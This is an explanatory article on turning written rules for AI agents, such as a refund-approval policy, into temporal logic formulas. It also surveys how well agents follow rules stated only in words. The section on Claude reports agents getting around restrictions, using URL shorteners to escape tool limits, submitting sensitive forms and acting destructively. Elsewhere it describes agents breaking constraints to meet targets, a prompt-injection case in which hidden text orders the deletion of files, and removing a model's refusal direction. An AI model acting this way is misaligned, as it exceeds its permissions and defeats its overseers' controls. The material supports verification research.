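# Translating natural-language constraints into temporal logic for verifiable agent behaviour

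## What is a temporal logic formula, and when does an agent's behaviour satisfy it?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating in what order things may or must happen. It grew out of tense logic, which philosophers devised to study statements about the past and the future, and in the 1970s computer scientists adapted it to reason about programs. Engineers now also use it to write rules for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools: they look up orders, send emails, move money. A company that puts such an agent on its customer service desk might give it this rule:

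> A refund of more than $500 requires a supervisor's approval for that charge.

The company can put the sentence in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, even forty messages later. This is end-to-end language conditioning, which uses no formula. Alternatively, in a formal pipeline, a person or a language model translates the sentence into a temporal logic formula, and a program uses the formula to plan, check or block the agent's actions. A company can use both approaches at once.

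A temporal logic formula fixes the meaning of a rule in advance. It divides all possible records of behaviour into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, so any two programs that check it correctly will agree on every case. Under end-to-end language conditioning, the model instead interprets the rule afresh each time a refund comes up. A formula may still not divide the records the way the company intended, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in getting that division right.

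### Traces and atomic propositions

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a trace, which is a step-by-step record of an agent's actions and observations. Designers differ on what goes into a step. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, record the inputs and outputs of each tool call along with the state of the data behind the tools. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give each agent action one step. They add a tool's answer to the record of the call, and they give incoming messages no step of their own. In their traces, "the next step" therefore means the agent's next action, while in a log that gives each tool reply its own line, it would often mean the reply.

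An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step of a trace. The refund rule needs two:

- *r*: at this step the agent issues a refund of more than $500.
- *a*: at this step a supervisor's approval arrives.

In the logic, a step is the set of atomic propositions that are true at that step. An approval followed by a large refund is the two-step trace {a}, {r}, and a step where the agent only looks up an order is the empty set.

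The logic doesn't define refunds or supervisors, so a program has to compute the truth value of *r* from an actual tool call. Tying propositions to such tests is called grounding. The $500 threshold is part of the proposition, and the temporal operators can't alter it. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar case with a limit of $42. When the agent proposes a refund of $50, the proposition "the agent calls the refund tool" is true and "the amount is at most 42" is false. If an agent splits a $600 refund into two of $300, *r* is false both times, and rearranging the operators won't change that.

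The proposition *a* needs the same care, since asking for approval and getting it are different events. AWS's *Temporal policies*, which documents the Dogwood rule language for agents, separates the request for an action from the response that follows when the action completes. The choice between them can determine whether a rule works. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 cap on transfers that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up responses lets all three through because none has settled yet, while the same rule written over requests stops the third.

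### The operators

Formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with operators that refer to other steps. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the best-known language of this kind. "Linear" means that each formula is about a single sequence of events, the one that took place. In the table, each trace lists its steps in order, and a dash marks a step where neither *p* nor *q* is true.

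| Operator | Meaning | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step | –, p | p, – |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step | –, –, p | –, –, – |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step | p, p, p | p, –, p |
| p U q ("until") | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | p, p, q | p, p, p |
| p W q ("weak until") | as p U q, except that q may never come if p stays true to the end | p, p, p | p, –, q |
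| O p ("once") | p is true now or was true at some earlier step | p, –, – (judged at step 3) | –, –, p (judged at step 2) |

Each operator has a precise definition relative to a trace π and a step *i*. For traces that end, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, gave these clauses in 2013, where ⊨ means "satisfies" and *last* is the final step:

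- π, i ⊨ X φ when i < last and π, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ when there is a step j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, such that π, j ⊨ ψ, and π, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

The other future operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. The past operator O mirrors F, with π, i ⊨ O φ when π, j ⊨ φ for some j ≤ i. O φ is therefore true if φ is true at the present step. *Reelay* (2026), which describes a tool for checking such formulas on live data, states this convention explicitly. A whole trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the trace's first step.

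The difference between U and W is easy to miss because English uses "until" for both. "Keep the customer on hold until the supervisor answers" normally implies that the supervisor will answer, as U requires. "Don't issue the refund until the supervisor approves" needs W, because the supervisor may well refuse.

### The refund rule as a formula

With *r* and *a* in hand, the rule becomes

**G(r → O a)**

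At every step, if the agent issues a refund of more than $500 (r), an approval has arrived at that step or earlier (O a). We test a trace one step at a time, working out O a and then checking whether r → O a is true. The implication is false only when r is true and O a is false.

| Trace | Step | r | a | O a | r → O a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, then refund | 1 | false | true | true | true |
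| | 2 | true | false | true | true |
| Refund, then approval | 1 | true | false | false | **false** |
| | 2 | false | true | true | true |
| Neither | 1 | false | false | false | true |
| | 2 | false | false | false | true |

Under G, a trace passes only if the last column is "true" at every step, so the approval followed by a refund passes and the refund followed by an approval fails. In the failing trace, the late approval makes step 2 true but leaves step 1 false. The trace with neither event also passes, correctly, because an agent that issues no large refund has not broken the rule.

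The same rule has a form that uses only future operators:

**(¬r) W a**

No large refund happens until an approval arrives, and if no approval ever arrives, no large refund happens at all. On the first trace *a* is true at once, so there is no earlier step at which *r* could do harm. On the second, *r* is true at step 1, before any approval, and the formula fails. On the third, ¬r stays true to the end, which is enough for W. (It would not be enough for U, and the slip from one to the other is among the commonest ways to get this rule wrong.)

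The same traces satisfy both formulas, which makes them logically equivalent. If *a* is ever true, G(r → O a) fails exactly when some *r* comes before the first *a*, since only such an *r* has no approval at or before it. The formula (¬r) W a fails in the same case. If *a* is never true, both formulas reduce to G ¬r. The equivalence depends on evaluating both from the start of the trace. At step 2 of the trace {a}, {r}, the formula with O is true because the approval is in the past, but the formula with W is false. This difference matters when the rule is nested inside a larger formula.

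Both forms are well established. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common kinds of requirement, lists "S precedes P" as ¬P W S. Xiao and colleagues write "refund only after a policy check" as (¬r U c) ∨ G ¬r, which is ¬r W c written out in full. The past form stays closer to the English sentence. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey, reports wide agreement that past operators make specifications shorter and more intuitive, and adds that removing them can make a formula exponentially longer. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) notes that, over finite traces, formulas with only past operators have the same expressive power as formulas with only future ones. Converting the refund rule is easy, but the paper says that conversion is computationally demanding in general.

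Both formulas accept a trace in which *r* and *a* are true at the same step. This can't happen with one tool call per step, but agents do issue calls in parallel. If the log records parallel calls as a single step, a refund issued alongside its approval would satisfy both formulas. G(r → Y O a), where Y means "at the previous step", requires the approval to come at an earlier step than the refund.

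LTL has no formula for a permission such as "The agent may refund up to $500 without asking." De Giacomo and Vardi observe that linear-time logics describe the runs that actually happen and cannot express which runs are possible. The only way to respect a permission in a formal pipeline is to include no formula that forbids the permitted act.

### What happened to "for that charge"

Suppose a supervisor approves a refund on charge 17 and the agent then refunds $900 on charge 23. The trace is {a}, {r}, which satisfies both formulas but violates the sentence. An atomic proposition is either true or false and cannot include a charge number, so the translation lost "for that charge" when it used *a* to mean any approval.

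First-order temporal logic restores it. There the basic statements take arguments, and the formula can quantify over them:

**∀c G(r(c) → O a(c))**

Here r(c) means that the agent issues a refund of more than $500 on charge c, and a(c) means that an approval for charge c arrives. At the second step, r(23) is true and no approval for charge 23 has arrived, so the trace now fails.

Working systems for agents carry data in this way. One rule in the language of Kamath and colleagues lets an agent open the details of an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it returned owns *that* order. Kamath and colleagues translate such rules into first-order logic and use a solver to decide whether the conditions can hold together. An example in AWS's documentation lets an agent sell shares only if an approval arrived within the past hour for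 the same stock and the same number of shares. This is almost the same as the refund rule, with a stock in place of the charge number.

InfoQ reports two drawbacks of this added power. Dogwood can take longer to reach a decision as the event log grows, and its temporal conditions are not covered by the automated analysis available for Cedar, the simpler language it extends. Xiao and colleagues keep the logic propositional and handle the data in the grounding. Their monitor stores values during the session, and a proposition can test whether a field of the current call matches a stored value. In the extreme case, the whole rule can be reduced to a single proposition *u*, "a refund of more than $500 on a charge with no recorded approval", and the formula G ¬u. This formula is trivial to check, but the temporal part of the rule is now in bookkeeping code, where a reader of the formula cannot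 see it.

Even the first-order version lets one approval for charge 17 cover two refunds of $600 on that charge, or ten. The English rule doesn't say whether a refund uses up its approval, so whoever writes the formula has to decide. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga et al., 2025) discusses the same issue in rules of the form "every request gets a response". The standard formula G(req → F resp) accepts two requests followed by one response. This is fine for a diner who calls a waiter twice, but wrong for someone who puts two coins into a vending machine. The paper shows that LTL cannot express one-to-one matching, because it requires counting without a limit.

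Work on agents and robots uses two further extensions. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, as in "within the past hour", and Dogwood is based on a first-order version of it. Signal temporal logic applies similar operators to quantities that vary continuously, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a wall.

### Traces that end

LTL goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which was motivated by operating systems and other programs that, unlike a customer service session, are not expected to end. Halting is "rather an abnormal situation" for such a program, so it has no final output to judge. Pnueli concentrated on two kinds of requirement: invariance, where something holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one situation always leads to another sooner or later. In today's notation these are G φ and G(φ → F ψ). The standard reading of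 LTL therefore assumes infinite traces.

An agent's session usually ends, either because the customer leaves or because the task is done. Xiao and colleagues therefore define a session as a finite path, and *Time to Reason* (2026) makes the same observation about planning and process mining, the analysis of business procedures from event logs. LTLf, the version of LTL that De Giacomo and Vardi studied, keeps LTL's syntax but interprets it over finite traces.

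The refund rule means the same under both readings, but other formulas change meaning, sometimes badly. Suppose a company wants its agent to keep customers informed and writes G F m, where *m* is "the agent sends the customer a message". Over infinite traces, this requires infinitely many messages. Over finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it requires only that *m* be true at the last step, because the last step must itself have an *m* at or after it. An agent that sends nothing for fifty steps and then sends one message at the last step would satisfy the formula.

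The operator X also behaves differently at the last step, where X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. For example, the rule "the action after a large refund must be a receipt" is written G(r → X e), and a session that stops right after a large refund violates it. If the company would rather excuse that session, it needs the "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step by default. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) recommends weak operators when, as here, the observed behaviour is too short to show whether the rule was met.

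O also covers only events since the start of the finite trace. In AWS's system, the history is limited to one session, identified by an ID that the caller supplies. An approval from yesterday's session does not count today, so O a is false and the refund needs a new approval, which may or may not be what a company wants.

### Safety and liveness

An agent can violate some constraints irreversibly partway through a run, while others can still be satisfied as long as it keeps running. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave this distinction its standard form, treating a property as a set of infinite executions. A property is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into the set. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in the set.

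The refund rule is a safety property. If the agent issues a large refund without approval, it violates the rule at that step, and no later event can undo the violation. "Every large refund must be followed by an email to the customer", G(r → F e), is a liveness property, because however long the agent has gone without sending the email, it could still send it at the next step. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because the agent violates it once the deadline passes without an email.

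Many formulas combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" was one of their examples. In the refund example, (¬r) U a is the conjunction of (¬r) W a, which is the refund rule, and F a, which requires that an approval eventually come. Writing U instead of W therefore adds a liveness property that the refund rule doesn't include.

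De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word for F φ in LTLf, because a trace that ends without φ violates the formula. But the distinction between safety and liveness still matters while the session is running. Xiao and colleagues treat the missing email as a pending obligation and count it as a failure only when the session closes. A monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows, can stop an unapproved refund before it goes through, but it has no single action to stop when the email is missing. As of August 2026, Dogwood did not yet cover rules about what must eventually happen, though InfoQ lists liveness properties on Dogwood's roadmap.

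## How do agents follow constraints that are given only in words?

An agent can also work without a formula or a monitor. The refund rule is then only an English sentence, and whether the agent follows it depends on how a language model responds to that sentence when a customer asks for a $900 refund.

### From the sentence to the action

The company puts the rule in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation. The model reads it together with descriptions of the tools, the customer's messages, its own earlier replies and the results of tool calls. All of this forms one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A tool call is text too. The model writes the name of the refund tool, a charge number and an amount, and the surrounding software executes the call. If *s* is the rule and *h* is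 everything that has happened so far, the agent's behaviour is a probability distribution:

**P(action | s, h)**

The rule matters only to the extent that having *s* in the text changes this distribution.

Developers train models to follow instructions written in words. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned a model on responses that people had written. They then asked people to rank alternative outputs, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards outputs with high predicted rankings. Later, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text returned by tools. If the system prompt contains an approval rule, the model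 should then keep following it even when a customer writes "ignore the approval rule".

This training doesn't have to involve refunds of more than $500. The model learns a general tendency to follow the instructions it is given, including ones it may never have seen, so the company can change $500 to $300 and get different behaviour without retraining the model.

This is also why nobody can find the rule by inspecting the system. The sentence is readable, but it is only an input, and the weights that turn it into action are also used for every other sentence the model processes. The formula G(r → O a) requires P(large refund | s, h) to be zero for every history *h* that contains no approval. A tester can estimate this probability for a given history by running the model many times, but there are far too many histories to try, and the probability may change with the customer's tone or the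 contents of a forwarded email.

Looking inside the model has helped only a little so far. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a single direction in the internal activity of each of 13 open chat models that governs whether the model refuses harmful requests. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing. But this direction governs refusal in general, and it doesn't show which refunds a model would refuse.

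Robots that take instructions in words work in much the same way, but produce movements instead of text. For *RT-2* (2023), Brohan and colleagues took a model trained on images and text and trained it further on robot demonstrations. The model receives a camera image and a sentence such as "pick up the can", and produces a string of numbers that encode how the arm should move, turn and grip. Such models, called vision-language-action models, learn which movements went with which sentences in the training data, and those sentences mostly name tasks. A prohibition such as "keep the cup away from the laptop" will change the arm's path only if the training data connects those words with a different path. In other robots, a language model plans the steps and a separate controller carries them out, so the planner is in the same position as the refund agent.

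### Why leave a rule in words?

Many rules are hard to translate into temporal logic. "Don't pressure a customer who seems upset" has no obvious atomic propositions, and a list of upsetting words would be a poor substitute for reading the conversation. A language model can apply the rule as written. It can also apply rules to a new tool right away, whereas with a formula, somebody must first ground the propositions in that tool.

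A model may also catch evasions that a rule's literal wording allows. For example, it might apply the $500 limit according to its purpose and treat the two halves of a split refund as one. But the company can't tell beforehand whether it will.

When constraints are given in words, a company that switches to a better model also gets better rule-following from the same sentences, whereas a better model does not fix a badly written formula. The customer service benchmarks show roughly how much rule-following has improved this way.

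### How often do agents keep written policies?

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) established the design that these tests follow. The agent gets the written policy of a shop or an airline, along with tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. It was also inconsistent. In the shop, its chance of succeeding at the same task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%.

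Its successor, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added a telecom help desk where the customer also has to act, for instance by changing phone settings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), no model scored above 49% on the telecom tasks when the benchmark came out in June 2025, and GPT-5 scored 97% two months later.

That is a very fast improvement, but the score doesn't measure rule-keeping alone. An agent can fail because it misdiagnosed the phone, or pass despite breaking a rule about the order of its actions. The original shop and airline policies require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it changes anything, but an agent that changes a booking first and asks afterwards can still leave the database correct. Comparing final databases cannot detect this kind of violation, which temporal logic can describe.

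Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent has followed a policy. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case from a benchmark's airline tasks. The policy barred flight changes on basic economy tickets, and the expected answer was a refusal. Claude noticed that the policy allowed cabin changes, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure, but Anthropic considered the solution legitimate. An airline might see it as good service or as a loophole, and the written policy doesn't settle which. A formula forbidding flight changes while the ticket is basic economy would have allowed the same workaround, but a reviewer could have discovered this in advance.

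Agents did worse on long workplace procedures. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested them on more than 1,800 tasks from ten industrial domains, each with a written standard operating procedure and simulated tools. An agent that simply called tools completed 27% of the tasks on average, and one that alternated written reasoning with tool calls completed 48%. When given many more tools than a task needed, agents called wrong ones nearly every time. These figures are for models now several generations old and, like those from τ²-bench, count every kind of error.

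Li, Fung and colleagues came closer to testing whether agents follow rules in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They built 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent had a performance target that was easier to hit by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Nine of the twelve models they tested broke the constraint in 30% to 50% of cases. The scenarios deliberately put the target and the constraint in conflict, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in routine work. They do show that a model can understand a constraint and still break it to meet a target, so better comprehension alone won't solve the problem.

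### More rules and longer tasks

A real policy may contain dozens of rules, and models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report and raised the number of keywords it had to include from 10 to 500. At 500, the best model followed 68% of the instructions. Models also tended to favour instructions earlier in the list. Including a keyword is far simpler than applying a refund policy, so the failures can't be blamed on hard or ambiguous rules.

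Long tasks create a second problem, partly because small chances of breaking a rule add up. Suppose an agent has *n* occasions to break a rule during a task and keeps it each time with probability *p*. If the occasions are independent, the probability of completing the task without a violation is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99 and 50 occasions, this is about 0.61. With *p* = 0.999 it is about 0.95, but over 1,000 occasions it drops to about 0.37. Real errors are not independent, because an agent that has misread a rule will tend to break it repeatedly. Violations are therefore concentrated in fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but the risk over a long task can still be high even when violations are rare per action.

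The probability *p* may fall as the conversation goes on. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave chat models a system prompt and tested at intervals whether they still followed it. They found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, and traced part of it to the model's attention mechanism, which gave the system prompt less weight as the conversation grew longer. They tested LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, which are far less capable than current models, so the eight-round figure shouldn't be applied to models today.

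### Robots and household hazards

Most tests of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, have covered common-sense safety. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave language-model planners 750 tasks in a simulated home, some of them hazardous. Even the most cautious agent rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. The agents had no written list of forbidden acts, so the result shows that their general training gave little protection, but not how well they would follow an explicit rule.

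*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject because it checks order. Its 161 household scenarios contain 388 safety risks. It scores whether the agent takes a precaution before or after the step that makes it necessary, so turning off the stove counts only if it happens at the right point. Lu and colleagues found that current agents often missed such precautions. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but often reduced task completion.

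### When Claude met a restriction

Benchmarks use invented companies, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used URL shortening services to escape the limits of its own fetch tool. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

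According to the Ukrainian-language news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the agents had also been working on problems that required finding things online. The report says Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July and acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could control its agents.

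Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than earlier security incidents. The cases are still instructive because several of the restrictions were not written in a prompt. A fee or a limit in a tool implies a rule that a conscientious employee would probably recognise, but Claude too often treated the barrier as part of the task it had to finish. Adding "do not work around restrictions" to the prompt might help, but the same model would have to interpret that instruction, and would first have to recognise a URL shortener as a workaround.

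Such behaviour can matter even when it is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of the completions that the company monitored. That could still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions. The rate would also be higher if it counted only completions that involved a restriction, which most presumably do not. In one set of tests where testers had pre-filled part of the text, the same notes report destructive behaviour in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. The newer model did much better, but a company can infer little from the low monitoring figure about how its agent will behave in a difficult situation.

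### A second model that enforces the words

A company can keep its rules in English and have an LLM judge enforce them instead of the agent. An LLM judge is a language model that checks whether a proposed action complies with a rule. Google offers a version called Semantic governance policies, which was in preview in November 2026.

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a component called Agent Gateway, which intercepts the model's response when it proposes a tool call, before the response reaches the agent. The gateway looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to a policy engine, along with the proposed call and the chat history. A language model in the engine checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the company's rules. If the call fails either check, the engine removes it and returns a denial with a reason, which the agent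 can pass on to the user.

One of Google's sample rules disallows automated refunds above $75, so the engine should reject a refund on an $89 order. Another allows shipping requests "only for addresses that have been previously validated". This temporal constraint has the same form as G(r → O a), but Google Cloud states that the engine evaluates the policy as written and that "it is not translated to a special-purpose policy language". The judge has to infer from the chat history whether a validation took place, whether it was for this address, and what "validated" means.

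Google makes much the same case for plain language, arguing that compliance staff can write the rules themselves, change them without redeploying the agent, and cover business logic too complex to hard-code.

The check on the user's request can block actions that a list of company rules could easily miss. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, recounts Google's example of a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only policy keeps unreleased quarterly results inside the company. The engine lets the agent email the results to the controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. Then the agent opens a planning document containing hidden text that tells it to delete the drafts in a forecasts folder. The policy doesn't mention deletion, but the engine blocks the call because the user never asked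 for the drafts to be deleted. To block the same call with formulas, somebody would have had to think of deletion beforehand.

The policy in this example applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". Whoever writes a rule for a language model has to anticipate such excuses, because the model processes them along with the rest of its input. A temporal logic formula would not need the clause, because none of its propositions represent excuses.

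A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says that verdicts may vary because they come from a probabilistic model, and recommends a dry run before enforcement. The judge can also use only the information it is given, so if a rule depends on the date of the earnings release, the company has to put that date in the agent's instructions. The engine does not evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. Faisal (2026) points out in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* that the engine also does not evaluate replies that contain only text. An agent that can't email the results to an investor could therefore still reveal them in a chat.

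This arrangement improves on an agent policing itself because a forbidden call must get past the judge even if someone has talked the agent into making it. But the judge reads much of the same conversation, including any text that misled the agent, and that text may mislead the judge too. Its verdict is another probability distribution over words, and the only rule the company can inspect is still the sentence it wrote. The engine logs each verdict and the judge's reasoning so that people can review them afterwards. Faisal reports that Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agent security.

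## How is a sentence turned into a formula?

To write the refund rule as a formula, a person picks out the phrases that describe events, chooses operators to connect them, and decides what each phrase means in terms of tool calls. Automatic translators usually do these steps separately. *Lifting* replaces the phrases with placeholders, so that "Don't issue a large refund until a supervisor approves" becomes "Don't do A until B". *Translation*, in the narrow sense, turns this into (¬A) W B. *Grounding* then maps A and B to conditions a program can test.

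Most of the research is on robots and spacecraft, so most of the examples in this section involve places and sensors. But the rules take much the same forms as a company's, such as "do this before that", "never do this" and "keep doing this until that happens".

### One command, step by step

The clearest early example is Lang2LTL, a system for robots that move around a city or a building. Liu, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023). The robot has a database of landmarks. Each entry holds an identifier, a description (name, street, type of shop) and a function that returns "true" when the robot is near the landmark. Suppose somebody tells the robot, "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank."

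1. **Find the phrases that name things.** GPT-4, prompted with a few examples, copies out "the store on Main Street" and "the bank". It has to take the whole phrase, because "Main Street" alone is also a name but not the destination.
2. **Match each phrase to the map.** A language model converts the phrase and every landmark description into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system picks the landmark whose vector makes the smallest angle with the phrase's vector. Here it picks *walmart* and *chase*.
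3. **Put in placeholders.** The command becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B."
4. **Translate the lifted sentence.** A smaller model, trained for this one job, writes F A ∧ (¬A U B).
5. **Put the landmarks back.** The result is F *walmart* ∧ (¬*walmart* U *chase*), and a planner looks for a route that satisfies it.

This formula uses the strong "until", which was a mistake in the refund rule but is harmless here. F A already requires the robot to reach the store, so the robot can't satisfy the weak version by staying away forever, and the two versions are equivalent.

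Lang2LTL matches phrases to the map before it translates, but this order doesn't affect the translation because the model in step 4 receives only placeholders. Lifting is useful mainly because the model has to handle only about ten operators and five placeholders instead of every shop in the city, and it needs no retraining when the robot moves to another city.

Lang2LTL produced the right formula for 81.83% of commands in 21 cities that were new to it. Finding the phrases and matching them each worked about 98% of the time, so most of the errors came from step 4. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when a command needed a type of formula that was missing from the training data. Lang2LTL could not resolve pronouns, and if the map contained two identical Starbucks branches, it chose one at random.

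Few researchers would now build the system this way, but newer systems still divide the work into the same steps. They find phrases by labelling the words of the sentence, then match each phrase to an item on a list of what the machine can do. Step 4 has several competing designs, each aimed at a different kind of error.

### Training a small model or prompting a large one

A model trained on full sentences from one field learns that field's vocabulary along with the logic, and does badly in other fields. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by training on lifted sentences from many sources.

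Chen and colleagues built their training data by generating random formulas with a program, having GPT-3 translate them into English, and having people correct the English where it didn't match the formula. This produced about 15,000 sentence-formula pairs for some 150 hours of human work, and older datasets supplied another 13,000. They then fine-tuned T5, a model that converts one text into another, to do the translation, and used GPT-3 at this stage only to find the propositions. Together, the two models correctly translated at least 95% of sentences in each of three fields (circuits, navigation and office email). GPT-4, given whole sentences and a few examples, correctly translated between 62% and 87%.

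The notation used for formulas greatly affected accuracy. The larger T5 model reached 97.5% on Chen and colleagues' synthetic test set when operators were written as words, with "and" and "until" placed between their arguments, as in English. Accuracy fell to 73% when operators came before their arguments. Liu and colleagues had chosen operator-first notation because it needs no brackets.

Prompting a general model avoids collecting training data. The prompt lists the operators, gives a few example pairs such as "visit b" and F b, and ends with the new sentence. In 2023 this was clearly the weaker method, but in tests from November 2026, described below, prompted Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat every small fine-tuned model. Small models are still attractive where a robot has no network connection or a company doesn't want to send its rules to an outside server.

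### Allowing only grammatical tokens

Both methods have the model write the formula one token at a time, choosing from its whole vocabulary. For T5 that is about 32,000 tokens, nearly all of them useless in a formula, and the model can open a bracket and never close it. Chen and colleagues repaired such errors afterwards with hand-written rules, while Lang2LTL blocked them as the model wrote. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) introduces GraFT, a system that applies the grammar during training as well as while writing.

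While the model writes the formula, a parser tracks its position. Before each token, the parser lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The system sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and the model chooses from the list. In GraFT, between 1 and 20 tokens remain at each step.

A simplified grammar is enough to follow this by hand. At any moment the parser either expects a formula to begin or has just seen one end. If it expects a formula, the legal tokens are an opening bracket, "not", "next", "finally" (F), "globally" (G), A and B. If a formula has just ended, the legal tokens are "and", "or", "implies" and "until", plus a closing bracket if one is still open, or the end marker if none is. For the Main Street command:

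| Written so far | What may come next | The model picks |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | start of a formula | finally |
| finally | start of a formula | A |
| finally A | connective or end marker | and |
| finally A and | start of a formula | ( |
| finally A and ( | start of a formula | not |
| finally A and ( not | start of a formula | A |
| finally A and ( not A | connective or closing bracket | until |
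| finally A and ( not A until | start of a formula | B |
| finally A and ( not A until B | connective or closing bracket | ) |
| finally A and ( not A until B ) | connective or end marker | end marker |

Suppose that after "finally A" the model gives the word "then" a score of 3, "and" a score of 2 and "until" a score of 1. If these were the only tokens, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%, and the model would most likely write "then", which isn't part of the language. Masking out "then" raises the probability of "and" to 73% and "until" to 27%.

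During training, the parser follows the correct formula instead of the model's own output. Let *z* be the scores, *y* the correct token, *V* the whole vocabulary and *Vₜ* the legal tokens at step *t*. The usual training loss and GraFT's version are:

- L = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_{v∈V} exp(z_v) )
- L′ = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_{v∈Vₜ} exp(z_v) )

The sum in L′ has fewer terms and all of them are positive, so L′ can never exceed L. This holds for any model, so a lower value isn't evidence of better translation. L′ helps in practice because illegal tokens no longer affect the training updates, so training can focus on distinguishing "and" from "until" instead of on avoiding "then".

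GraFT also changes how lifting works. A chat model asked to copy a sentence with placeholders in it may change the wording, and English and colleagues describe one dropping the word "eventually". GraFT instead uses BERT, a small model that reads a whole text at once, to label each word with a number. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "asset" and "it" both get a 2, while "24th", "avenue" and "there" get a 3. Words such as "if" and "near" get a 0 and stay in the sentence. This method handles the pronouns that Lang2LTL could not, and it cannot drop words. On sentences with 11 to 15 propositions, GPT-4's lifting was about 70% accurate, while BERT's stayed above 95%.

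With 2,000 training examples, GraFT correctly translated 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.1% of the sentences in three sets of robot commands. With 500, it translated 97.7%, 91.5% and 85.0%. These tests ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card. But the three sets contain only 39, 188 and 142 different formulas, so a model can get many sentences right by recognising formulas from its training data. When English and colleagues left each set out of the training in turn and tested on it, accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%, which was still higher than NL2TL's in the same tests.

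### Taking a long requirement apart

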